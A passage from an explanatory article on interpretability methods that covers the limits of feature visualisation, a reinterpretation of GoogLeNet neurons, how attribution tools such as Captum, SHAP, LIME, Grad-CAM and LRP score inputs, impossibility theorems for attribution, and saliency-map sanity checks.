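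"No" in the table means that no rule can guarantee a good prediction, but a rule may still work well for many units. So the theorem does not contradict Borowski's finding that participants were right 82% of the time. Their assumptions about what units usually respond to happened to suit the channels they saw. According to Geirhos and colleagues, nobody can yet tell in advance which units will suit a viewer's assumptions.

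Researchers do not yet know how often real networks contain units that break these assumptions. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to produce, which is plausible but does not show that they are common. The theorem also counts an error on any possible input, including random noise, whereas most users care only about photographs or scans. But the same reasoning extends to collections of real images, because two functions can have the same five or ten highest points and still behave very differently near them. Blair Bilodeau, one of the paper's lead authors, and other colleagues have also proved a related limit for attribution scores.

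Geirhos and colleagues tested whether simpler units are easier to interpret. They took human interpretability scores for 84 GoogLeNet units from a later experiment by Zimmermann's group and compared them with how sharply each unit's gradient changed direction during optimisation. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps tended to have higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and score. How far the whole optimisation path strayed from a straight line had practically no relationship with the scores (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call this very preliminary evidence, and it is too weak for an auditor to use in deciding which visualisations to believe.

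### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for coming up with hypotheses to test by other means, but not for confirming them.

An auditor might find letter-like shapes in the visualisations of a network that reads chest X-rays, and suspect that it uses the labels that hospitals print on the scans. They could then cover the labels on real scans and measure how much the diagnosis score changes. If the score does not change, the suspicion was probably wrong, and the auditor will have lost only a little time. However, an auditor who finds no letter-like shapes cannot conclude that the network ignores the labels, because a unit may respond to many things that do not appear in the image that activates it most.

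The second recommendation is to combine visualisations with other methods, including real images from a dataset, as many researchers already do. Real images would pass the check on GoogLeNet by definition.

Combining the two kinds of image does not remove the limit in the theorem if both show only the unit's strongest responses. Images that activate the unit moderately would help more. In the example of the two fur detectors, one photograph that is half fur would tell them apart.

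These recommendations assume that the network has not been altered since training. A model's owner can alter a network so that its visualisations are misleading but its accuracy barely changes. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise regulators and other third parties not to rely on visualisations when they audit a model they did not train.

### A new reading of the "cat and car" neuron

Even the best-known neuron in this literature may have been mislabelled for years. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) made GoogLeNet neuron 4e:55 the standard example of a polysemantic neuron because it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It closely matches the neuron in *Feature Visualization* that responds to cats, foxes and cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, rejected the polysemantic interpretation in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

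On the new reading, the neuron detects a V shape. The technology writer Gao Yunyi (高允毅, 2026), in the Chinese-language report *推翻一切！*, lists some of the things that activate it: a fox's pointed face, a flame, the front of a car and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls and wheels, reduce its activation. The flame and the water jets are the most persuasive examples, because nobody who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would have expected them. They would be stronger evidence if the researchers had predicted them before looking at what activated the neuron.

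Gao also describes how the older tools misled people. The optimisation maximises a neuron's activation by any route, and the network had trained on a very large number of cats and dogs. The optimised images therefore picked up whiskers and fur, and viewers concluded that the neuron detected animals. Cammarata's team adjusted the constraints so that the optimisation follows the activations of real images more closely, which addresses much the same problem that Geirhos and colleagues found in GoogLeNet. They also studied what suppresses a neuron most, so that viewers can see the low end of its activation as well as the high end.

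*Zoom In* also presented the first circuit described as superposition, in which information about cars seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. When Olah and Cammarata found it in 2019, they thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. According to Gao, the team traced gradients through the circuit and removed connections to see what changed. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which helps the network recognise both cars and dogs.

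The essay also reconsiders why Cammarata and others had found almost no interpretable neurons in GoogLeNet's last layer before the class scores. Superposition was the leading explanation, but Cammarata now blames flaws in the architecture, which made the late layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made the result look even less coherent. Other researchers have since changed the standard architecture to help deep layers learn. In a model with such changes but the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

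Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were at work, networks with fewer neurons should have more neurons that respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Instead, the small versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large versions had separate neurons for particular cars. If other researchers can repeat this result, it would be stronger evidence against superposition in these networks than a new label for one neuron.

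Some neurons still respond to an odd mixture of things. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends its response to things that resemble what it already detects. Gao gives the example of a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers. Its response might spread to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would find the combination arbitrary, although each step made sense. This account is reasonable but quite flexible. A person could probably connect almost any two objects with enough intermediate steps, so the explanation needs evidence from the neuron's development during training. To look for such evidence, Cammarata retrained the original architecture and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, and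 reports that their responses spread to related things.

Other evidence fits less well. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) treats polysemantic neurons as a likely result of superposition, and reports that sparse autoencoders can split some of them into features with a more consistent meaning. This doesn't settle the question, because a sparse autoencoder might also split a true V detector into one feature for cat faces and another for cars. The EnergyDPS results for DINOv3 are harder to reconcile with the essay's title, because single neurons scored far below sparse features. That comparison depends on one image generator and one AI rater, but it suggests that single neurons are easier to interpret in some modern vision models than in others.

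Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and treats any single legibility score as a rough guide. According to a news summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata still considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Others, including inneratom-ai (2026) in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, have objected to the essay's claims about language models.

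Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company whose business would benefit if neural networks turned out to be easy to read. The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent replication, though it does not make the findings wrong.

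The 99–100% figure comes from networks that Cammarata trained with an improved architecture, which is the most important detail for a third party. The original architecture still produces messy late layers when Cammarata retrains it, and an auditor cannot replace the network that a hospital or bank already uses with a more legible one. The improved tools may help with an older network, but the auditor would still have to test each label on images that were not used to choose it.

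## How attribution toolkits score the causes of one output

Feature visualisation shows what a unit responds to in general, but a patient or a refused loan applicant usually wants to know why a model gave one particular output. Attribution tools address this question by assigning each input a share of the output. There are several ways to calculate these shares, and they can give different results even for a model with only two inputs.

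### What the user supplies and what comes back

To explain an output with a library such as Captum, the user supplies:

- the model, or any function that runs it and returns numbers;
- the input to explain, such as one scan or one row of a spreadsheet;
- the target, which is the output to explain, such as the score for "tumour";
- for many methods, a baseline, which is the reference input for the comparison.

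The library returns one score for each number, or feature, in the input. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* explains that a positive score means the feature raised the output and a negative score means the feature lowered it. The size of the score shows how strong the effect was. For an image, software usually displays the scores as a heat map.

In Captum, two lines of code are enough:

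```
ig = IntegratedGradients(model)
scores = ig.attribute(scan, target=3)
```

This code explains the score of the class numbered 3. It does not mention a baseline, so Captum uses zeros.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify the baseline by comparing attribution with how people assign blame. Someone who blames a cause implicitly compares what happened with what would have happened without it. A network has no built-in way to represent the absence of a cause, so the baseline represents it.

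A fire alarm with two sensors makes a convenient example. Let x1 be the smoke reading and x2 the heat reading, both from 0 to 1, and let the alarm's output be

f = x1 · x2

In a fire, both readings are 1 and the output is 1. In an empty room, which is the baseline, both readings are 0 and the output is 0. This leaves a change of 1 for an attribution method to divide between smoke and heat. A method satisfies completeness if its scores always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.

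### Gradient × input

The cheapest method multiplies each input by its gradient:

score_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

The gradient-times-input method scores each input by multiplying its value by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For a model that is just a weighted sum, the scores are exact, because each gradient is the input's weight and the product is the amount that input added to the total.

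For the alarm, the gradient for smoke equals the heat reading, and the gradient for heat equals the smoke reading. In a fire both gradients are 1, so smoke and heat each get a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output rose by only 1. Each gradient is calculated with the other sensor at 1, so the method counts their joint effect twice.

The method can also miss an effect completely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0 even though it is the only input and caused the whole rise.

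### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids both errors by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

score_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Both readings rise together from the empty room to the fire. When both are 0.3, both gradients are 0.3, and the gradients average 0.5 over the whole line. Smoke and heat therefore get 0.5 each, which adds up to 1. Completeness holds for almost any network, because adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change.

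Scores can also be negative. Captum's guide to the method, *Integrated Gradients*, uses the function ReLU(x1 − 1 − x2) with an input of (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1, and the scores are 1.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2.

Software cannot compute the gradient at every point on the line, so it uses a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. Captum's reference page, *Integrated Gradients*, lists a default of 50 steps, and PnPXAI, another open-source library, lists 20 on its page *IntegratedGradients*. Captum returns a "convergence delta", the gap between the sum of the scores and the real change in output, only if the user requests it.

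A small delta means the arithmetic is accurate, but the baseline may still be unsuitable. Suppose the baseline for the alarm is (1, 0), a kitchen full of smoke from burnt toast but with little heat. Smoke now has the same value in the baseline and the input, so it gets 0 and heat gets 1. The alarm and its output are unchanged, and the delta is zero with either baseline, but the output is now attributed to heat alone instead of equally to both sensors.

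Both sets of scores are correct, but they compare the alarm's response with different cases. The scores of 0.5 explain why the alarm responded more strongly than in an empty room, and the scores of 0 and 1 explain why it responded more strongly than to burnt toast. A person who sees only the scores cannot tell which comparison was used.

The formula also gives a score of zero to any feature with the same value as in the baseline. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels always score zero, even if the network recognised a black shape.

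The scores also depend on the choice of a straight-line path. If smoke rises before heat, smoke gets 0 and heat gets 1, and the opposite order reverses the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally.

### Shapley values

Shapley values use both orders and average the results. In general, the software adds the features to the baseline one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and repeats this for every possible order:

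φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n features. S is the set of features that come before feature i in an order, and f(S) is the output when only those features have their real values. For the alarm with the baseline (0, 0), whichever sensor comes second gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each sensor averages 0.5. With the baseline (1, 0), heat gets 1 in both orders. Integrated gradients gives the same results for both baselines.

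The two methods can differ on other functions. For example, a function might output the smaller of x1 and x2, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each, because the output stays at 0 until both x1 and x2 have changed from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that it is "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

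Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula for game theory in 1953. According to the textbook chapter *SHAP*, in 2011 Štrumbelj and Kononenko suggested using it to explain machine-learning predictions, but it did not become popular until Lundberg and Lee published SHAP with a new way to estimate the values.

Estimation matters because the exact calculation takes a lot of computation. Ten features have about 3.6 million orders but only 1,024 combinations of present and absent features, so software can run the model once for each combination. Thirty features have more than a billion combinations. One alternative is to sample orders at random, which takes about one model run per feature for each order. For models made of decision trees, which are common for spreadsheet data, SHAP's TreeExplainer uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

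Users may not notice when software switches to an estimate. According to R-bloggers' *Key improvements in shapviz and kernelshap* (2025), one R package uses sampling by default when a model has more than eight features. The same release corrected an error that had made some results slightly wrong for models with interactions among three or more features.

### LIME's local regression

LIME fits a simple model that imitates the network near one input. The software makes many copies of the input with some features switched off, runs each copy through the network, and looks for the weighted sum that best reproduces the outputs:

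minimise Σ π(z) · [f(z) − w₀ − Σ w_i z_i]²

In this formula, z is an altered copy, and z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficients w_i are the scores. For an image, each feature is usually a patch of similar pixels, since switching off a single pixel would hardly change the model's output. LIME needs no gradients, so it also works on a model that an outsider can only query.

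The alarm's input has four possible copies: both sensors on, smoke only, heat only, and neither. The alarm outputs 1 for the first and 0 for the rest. If all four copies count equally, the best fit gives smoke and heat 0.5 each. If a copy's weight halves for each sensor switched off, the scores rise to 0.67 each and no longer add up to 1. So the scores depend on how quickly the weights fall with distance, which the user or the software has to choose. The fit is also imperfect, because a weighted sum cannot express a rule that requires both sensors to be on. When all four copies count equally, the fit predicts 0.75 for the fire, but the alarm outputs 1.

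Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression to estimate Shapley values. Its weights come from Shapley's formula, and the fit must exactly match the network's output when all features are present and when all are absent. For the alarm, this gives 0.5 and 0.5. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* describes it as a more efficient way to get Shapley values than calculating them directly.

### Grad-CAM

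Grad-CAM produces heat maps for convolutional networks, the kind that applies the same detectors at every position of an image. It usually works on the last convolutional layer and computes, for each position p,

score(p) = ReLU( Σ_k w_k · a_k(p) )

where a_k(p) is the activation of channel k at that position. The weight w_k is the gradient of the target with respect to that channel, averaged over all positions.

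Suppose the target is "Labrador", the floppy-ear channel has a weight of 0.5, and a whisker channel has a weight of −0.3. At a position where their activations are 4 and 5, the score is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. At a position where only the whisker channel is active, again at 5, the score is −1.5. The ReLU turns this into 0, so the heat map doesn't show evidence against the class.

Grad-CAM needs only one forward and one backward pass, but its maps are coarse. In GoogLeNet, the last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 positions, so each score covers a patch of the image about 32 pixels wide. Software enlarges the map to fit the image, on the assumption that each position in the layer corresponds to the same place in the image. Grad-CAM also lacks completeness. For example, if smoke and heat were two channels in a layer with a single position, that position would get a score of 2.

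### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed it. Ideally, this preserves the total, so the input scores add up to the output. LRP doesn't require the user to choose a baseline input.

LRP has many versions. *Playing the Network Backward*, a 2026 paper that interprets such methods as a game between two players, concentrates on the αβ-rule. Leaving out biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums, *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives the rule as

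R_i = Σ_j ( α · z⁺_ij / Σ_k z⁺_kj − β · z⁻_ij / Σ_k z⁻_kj ) · R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and z⁺_ij and z⁻_ij are the sizes of neuron i's positive and negative contributions to neuron j. α − β must equal 1 to conserve total relevance. Software usually adds a small constant to the denominators to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2 and two inputs, which contributed +3 and −1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the inputs get 2 and 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, they get 4 and −2. Both pairs add up to 2, so conservation does not determine whether the explanation shows any negative evidence.

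Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can explain two networks differently even if their outputs are the same for every input. Suppose one network computes x1 + x2 directly and another computes (2x1 + x2) − x1, so both output 2 at (1, 1). With α = 1 and β = 0, LRP gives x1 and x2 a score of 1 each in the first network, but 1.33 and 0.67 respectively in the second. This is a serious flaw if the explanation is supposed to describe how the output depends on the inputs, but less of a problem for a researcher who wants to trace how a particular network arrives at its output.

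Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, create another difficulty. Their attention layers multiply values by attention weights, and both depend on the input, much like smoke and heat in the alarm. *Playing the Network Backward* describes some LRP variants that treat the attention weights as fixed and pass relevance back only through the values. If smoke were the attention weight and heat the value, heat would get all the credit, as it did with the burnt-toast baseline, although here the user never chose a baseline. Another variant, AttnLRP, also passes relevance back through the attention weights.

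Zennit specialises in LRP and lets users apply different rules to different layers. Captum also includes LRP, but its version stops with an error if a network reuses a component, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*. Captum's DeepLIFT is a related method that, unlike LRP, uses a baseline. On the toy network in Captum's introduction, DeepLIFT gave the same scores as integrated gradients and ran faster.

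| Method | Scores for smoke and heat in a fire | Do the scores add up? | Cost for one output | Libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 and 1 | Not in general | One backward pass | Captum |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5, from (0, 0) | Yes, to the change from the baseline | 20 to 300 calls | Captum, Zennit |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5, from (0, 0) | Yes, to the change from the baseline | Up to 2ⁿ runs for n features, fewer with sampling | SHAP, Captum |
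| LIME | 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.67 and 0.67 | Not in general | One run per altered copy | Captum |
| Grad-CAM | 2 for their shared position | Not in general | One backward pass | Captum |
| LRP | 0 and 1, with smoke as a fixed attention weight | Approximately, to the output itself | One backward pass | Zennit, Captum |

### Defaults that change the scores

Captum's default baseline of zero means different things depending on how the developer prepared the data. If a diagnostic model takes a patient's age in years, zero represents a newborn, but if the developer first subtracted the average age, as is common, it represents a patient of average age. For images, zero can mean black or an average colour. Other libraries have other defaults. PyHealth, a library for medical models, uses an "unknown" token as the baseline for categories such as diagnosis codes.

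SHAP usually replaces the single baseline with a background sample, a set of real examples that supply the values of missing features, and averages the scores over those examples. If half the background examples for the alarm are empty rooms and half are smoky kitchens, smoke gets 0.25 and heat gets 0.75. In lending, the sample might contain all applicants or only approved ones, and that choice can change the reasons a refused applicant receives.

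SHAP may use only part of the background sample that the user supplies. Since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, it has logged a message when this happens (SHAP *Release notes*, 2026). However, the message has the level "INFO", which Python hides by default.

Another choice is how to fill in missing features. SLDS LMU's lecture slides, *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation)*, suggest drawing random values. Suppose an alarm uses only smoke (f = x1), and smoke and heat occur together in half of the background examples and are both absent from the rest. The average output is 0.5 and the output in a fire is 1, which leaves 0.5 to explain. If the software fills in each feature independently, smoke gets 0.5 and heat gets 0. If it follows the correlation, each gets 0.25, because heat alone predicts smoke.

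Independent filling correctly shows that the alarm ignores heat, but it requires running the model on smoke without heat, which never occurs in the sample. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such combinations can distort the scores. Following the correlation avoids these combinations but gives credit to an input the model does not use. Independent filling is probably better for an auditor who wants to know what the model uses. Standard Kernel SHAP and Captum's Gradient SHAP both assume independence. Some versions of Kernel SHAP allow for correlations but need more computing.

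The number of samples can also change the scores a lot. On Captum's toy network, integrated gradients gave the three inputs scores of −0.59, −1.55 and −1.01. Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients at random points, gave −0.15, −1.62 and −1.58 with four samples. DeepLIFT SHAP used the same ten baselines without random sampling and gave almost the same scores as integrated gradients, so most of the difference between Gradient SHAP and integrated gradients probably comes from chance. Four samples are fine for a demonstration, but a user who copied that setting could get quite different scores on a second run.

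Finally, the scores depend on whether the user explains a logit or a probability. In the earlier two-class example, the probability of "Labrador" rose from 73% to 95% when the beagle logit fell from 2 to 0. Suppose a patch of the photograph caused that fall and left the Labrador logit unchanged. The patch's score would be 0 for the Labrador logit and 0.22 for its probability. Captum computes scores for whatever number the supplied function returns, so a developer can change them by including the softmax in the model or leaving it out.

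### Text generation and other recent additions

A language model predicts its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a full attribution is a table with a score for every pair of input and output tokens. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Captum's functions for computing these scores.

Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* demonstrates attribution methods on an unfinished prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, which the model completes with a list of hobbies. The model splits "Palm" into two tokens, so the tutorial scores whole phrases, such as the city or the occupation, rather than single tokens. Interpreto, the library from Poché and colleagues, scores whole words by default for a similar reason.

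When Captum removes a phrase, it leaves a gap by default, which can turn the prompt into nonsense. Captum's tutorial instead substitutes other words, such as "Sarah" for "Dave" and "Seattle" for "Palm Coast". "Palm Coast" made "playing golf" more likely and "hiking" less likely than "Seattle" did. The tutorial then changes the city and state together to avoid prompts about Seattle, Florida.

It also warns against removing only one phrase at a time. If the model predicts golf for anyone who is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast, removing either phrase changes nothing, so both get a score of 0. Shapley values would divide the credit between them. In the fire alarm example, the output needs both inputs, so removing one at a time gives each the full score of 1.

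Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* lists further defaults. Unless the user supplies an answer to explain, Captum lets the model generate up to 25 tokens. It runs one trial, so users who supply several replacements for each phrase have to request more trials to get an average. It also explains the logarithm of the probability, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80%. LIME and Kernel SHAP give scores only for the whole answer, not for each token.

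Captum 0.8.0, released in 2025, added two more gradient-based methods for language models and let the methods that alter the prompt reuse earlier calculations. It also added influence functions, which score training examples instead of parts of the input.

SHAP already supported language models by adding rules about groups of features to the Shapley calculation. Its main addition in this period came in June 2025, when it introduced the CoalitionExplainer and Winter values, which average only over orders of adding features that keep the members of a group next to each other. Suppose an alarm needs smoke, heat and carbon monoxide. Ordinary Shapley values give each a third of the credit. If the user groups smoke with carbon monoxide, heat gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. Grouping can make the scores easier to read and avoid some unrealistic combinations, but the scores then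 also depend on how the user groups the features.

Captum can now also score parts of an image for a model that answers in text. In a Captum tutorial, Google's Gemma 4 describes a photograph of a Volkswagen Beetle parked in front of a yellow wall. Captum covers one part of the photograph at a time and measures how much less likely the description becomes. Users can divide the photograph into a grid (20 cells in the tutorial) or have a separate model, SAM-2, outline the objects (14 segments). The grid is faster, but a cell that contains part of the car and part of the wall gets only one score, so the user cannot tell which of the two mattered.

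## What attribution scores can and cannot establish

Attribution scores often do not support the predictions people make from them about what a model would do with a different input. Most people told that their income raised a credit model's output by 0.2 would conclude that a higher income would raise it further. Similarly, a radiologist who sees a score of zero for a watermark on an X-ray would conclude that the diagnosis does not depend on the watermark.

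### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves how little an attribution score can establish. It considers a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within a distance δ of its real value and the other features stay the same. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with income near this applicant, or that it falls. The user chooses between them by applying a rule to the attribution scores, such as "a positive score means that the output rises".

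The rule's specificity is the chance that it is right when the first hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is the chance that it is right when the second is true. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst, because the user does not know which model produced the scores.

The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

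There are also two conditions. Some of the baseline values must lie more than δ away from the feature's real value. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include functions that follow either hypothesis near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition. Every rule then satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule based on the attribution scores can guarantee a better combination of accuracy on models that rise and models that fall than guessing does. If a rule is right at least 90% of the time for every model that falls, it can guarantee no more than 10% for models that rise. A coin toss is right 50% of the time for both kinds of model, and always answering "falls" is right every time for models that fall but never for models that rise.

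Two models that depend only on income show why. The baseline is an income of £20,000.

| Income | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (baseline) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| £35,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| £40,000 (the applicant) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| £45,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Completeness requires income to get a score of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in both models. A raise would help the applicant under model A and harm them under model B, but the explanations are identical.

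The general proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues keep the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and change its outputs further away until the baseline produces whatever score they want. Any local behaviour can therefore occur with any score. The theorem about feature visualisation is similar because it also relies on very different functions sharing one explanation.

For a small enough change in a feature, the plain gradient shows without error whether the output is sensitive to that change, because it does not depend on a distant baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even at this narrow task.

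Some people make the kind of inference the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. The conclusion may be true for those trials, but it does not follow from the values alone.

### Trained networks and the remedy

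A worst-case theorem does not show how well attribution works on networks trained in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks for each dataset and explained 20 examples per network. They used the attribution scores to predict whether increasing one feature would raise the output and whether that feature had an unusually strong effect. To check these predictions, they varied the feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs.

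SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image tests concerned single pixels, though, and few users would ask what happens if one pixel gets brighter. The results might differ for a larger feature, such as a whole watermark.

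Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with each feature's minimum value, but a user could not have known this in advance.

Attribution scores can also fail often on very simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues considered functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a certain range of baselines, a complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the true slope at x = 1 for between 25% and 50% of these functions.

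Their remedy is to define the question precisely and then run the model repeatedly to answer it. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output changes by at least ε when a feature moves by up to δ, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. The user tries n random values of the feature and reports an effect only if the output changes. This test never gives a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

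1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed rises very quickly when several features may have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a sensitivity of just over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. By the same calculation, twenty features would take about 200 million.

The lender can answer the applicant's question without attribution by running the model again with a higher income. The lender still has to decide which changes are realistic, for instance whether the applicant's savings would rise too.

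### When an explanation narrows down the possible models

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) start from what the user already knows about the model. Before seeing an explanation, the user can rule out every function that does not match the model's output for the input being explained. The explanation then rules out functions that would have received a different explanation. The paper calls the explanation informative if the remaining functions can produce fewer patterns of predictions than before on some random samples of other inputs.

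A model's gradient at one point is informative if the user knows that the model is a straight-line function, because the output and gradient at that point determine the whole function. If the function may also have wiggles, however small, the gradient is uninformative. A wiggle too small to affect any decision can still be steep, so the gradient at the applicant's exact position may describe only the wiggle.

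The same pattern appears for other kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the user knows the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | A function whose gradient has limited size and changes slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor: a simple rule that gives the same decision in most cases | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
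| Counterfactual: another input that gets the opposite decision | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A decision tree of limited depth |

Unlike gradients, SHAP takes distant inputs into account. But an applicant's SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If the applicant earns £41,327.50, a deep enough tree can treat that income differently from £41,327 and £41,328, so the scores may describe a band of incomes that contains no other applicant.

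Anchors without exceptions and nearest possible counterfactuals are informative explanations for trees of any depth, because each guarantees the decision for a whole region of inputs. In practice, counterfactual software searches for a nearby input and cannot guarantee that it has found the nearest.

The results support the paper's informal conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple. Günther and colleagues prove one version of this for tabular data and leave text and images for later research. "Informative" is also a very low standard, because an explanation can meet it without helping anyone.

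A lender can often state the maximum depth of its trees, but this may not satisfy the condition for SHAP, because many credit models add up hundreds of trees and the sum can be much more complex than any one of them. The recipient also has to know the limit, and letters to applicants are unlikely to mention it.

If one explanation is uninformative for a class of functions in the table, so is any finite number of them. For anchors, the proof covers only rules that do not overlap. The result assumes that a user rules out a function only if it contradicts an explanation outright. An auditor with 10,000 explanations would normally also rule out very improbable functions, but Günther and colleagues leave that kind of reasoning to future work.

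### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem shows how often attribution misleads people. Both cover models that training could produce but perhaps rarely does, such as a credit model that treats one income differently from incomes a few pence away. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. They see a problem mainly in high-risk uses, where recipients expect every explanation to be reliable.

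A user can also test a method on the task that matters to them. A lender could take 1,000 past applicants, use the scores to predict how a slightly higher income would change the model's output, and then run the model to check. If the predictions are nearly always right, the lender has some reason to trust the method for that model and that question. Such a result would not contradict the theorems, which concern what the scores guarantee when the user knows nothing else. The result would not carry over to another model, and the lender would have to repeat the test after retraining.

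These tests are less useful when the model's owner has a reason to hide something, because a developer can build a model whose attribution scores are misleading.

### Randomising the network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend at all on what a network has learned. They replaced the learned parameters of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output. After each stage, they recomputed the heat maps and compared them with the originals. A map that explains what the network learned should change a lot as the learned parameters are replaced.

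In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images. The researchers compared the heat maps from these networks with those from normally trained networks.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised.

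With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomising the network's layers. But the ranking of the scores from most negative to most positive lost almost all resemblance to the original as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. In an image of a white digit on a black background, black pixels always score zero, so the scores show a recognisable digit even when the network's parameters are random. A viewer could easily take this as evidence that the network had detected the digit.

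For comparison, Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Its pictures looked strikingly similar to some of the heat maps.

Later researchers disputed how much the test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the correct object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient. When an image contains only one object, maps from a trained network and a random one may both show its outline, and the test cannot distinguish a correct map from an accidental one.

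*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the result also depends on how the researchers draw the random parameters. *Playing the Network Backward* summarises a further objection from *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022): when randomisation starts at the output, some of the input's structure and the scale of the activations survive, so the maps can look deceptively similar.

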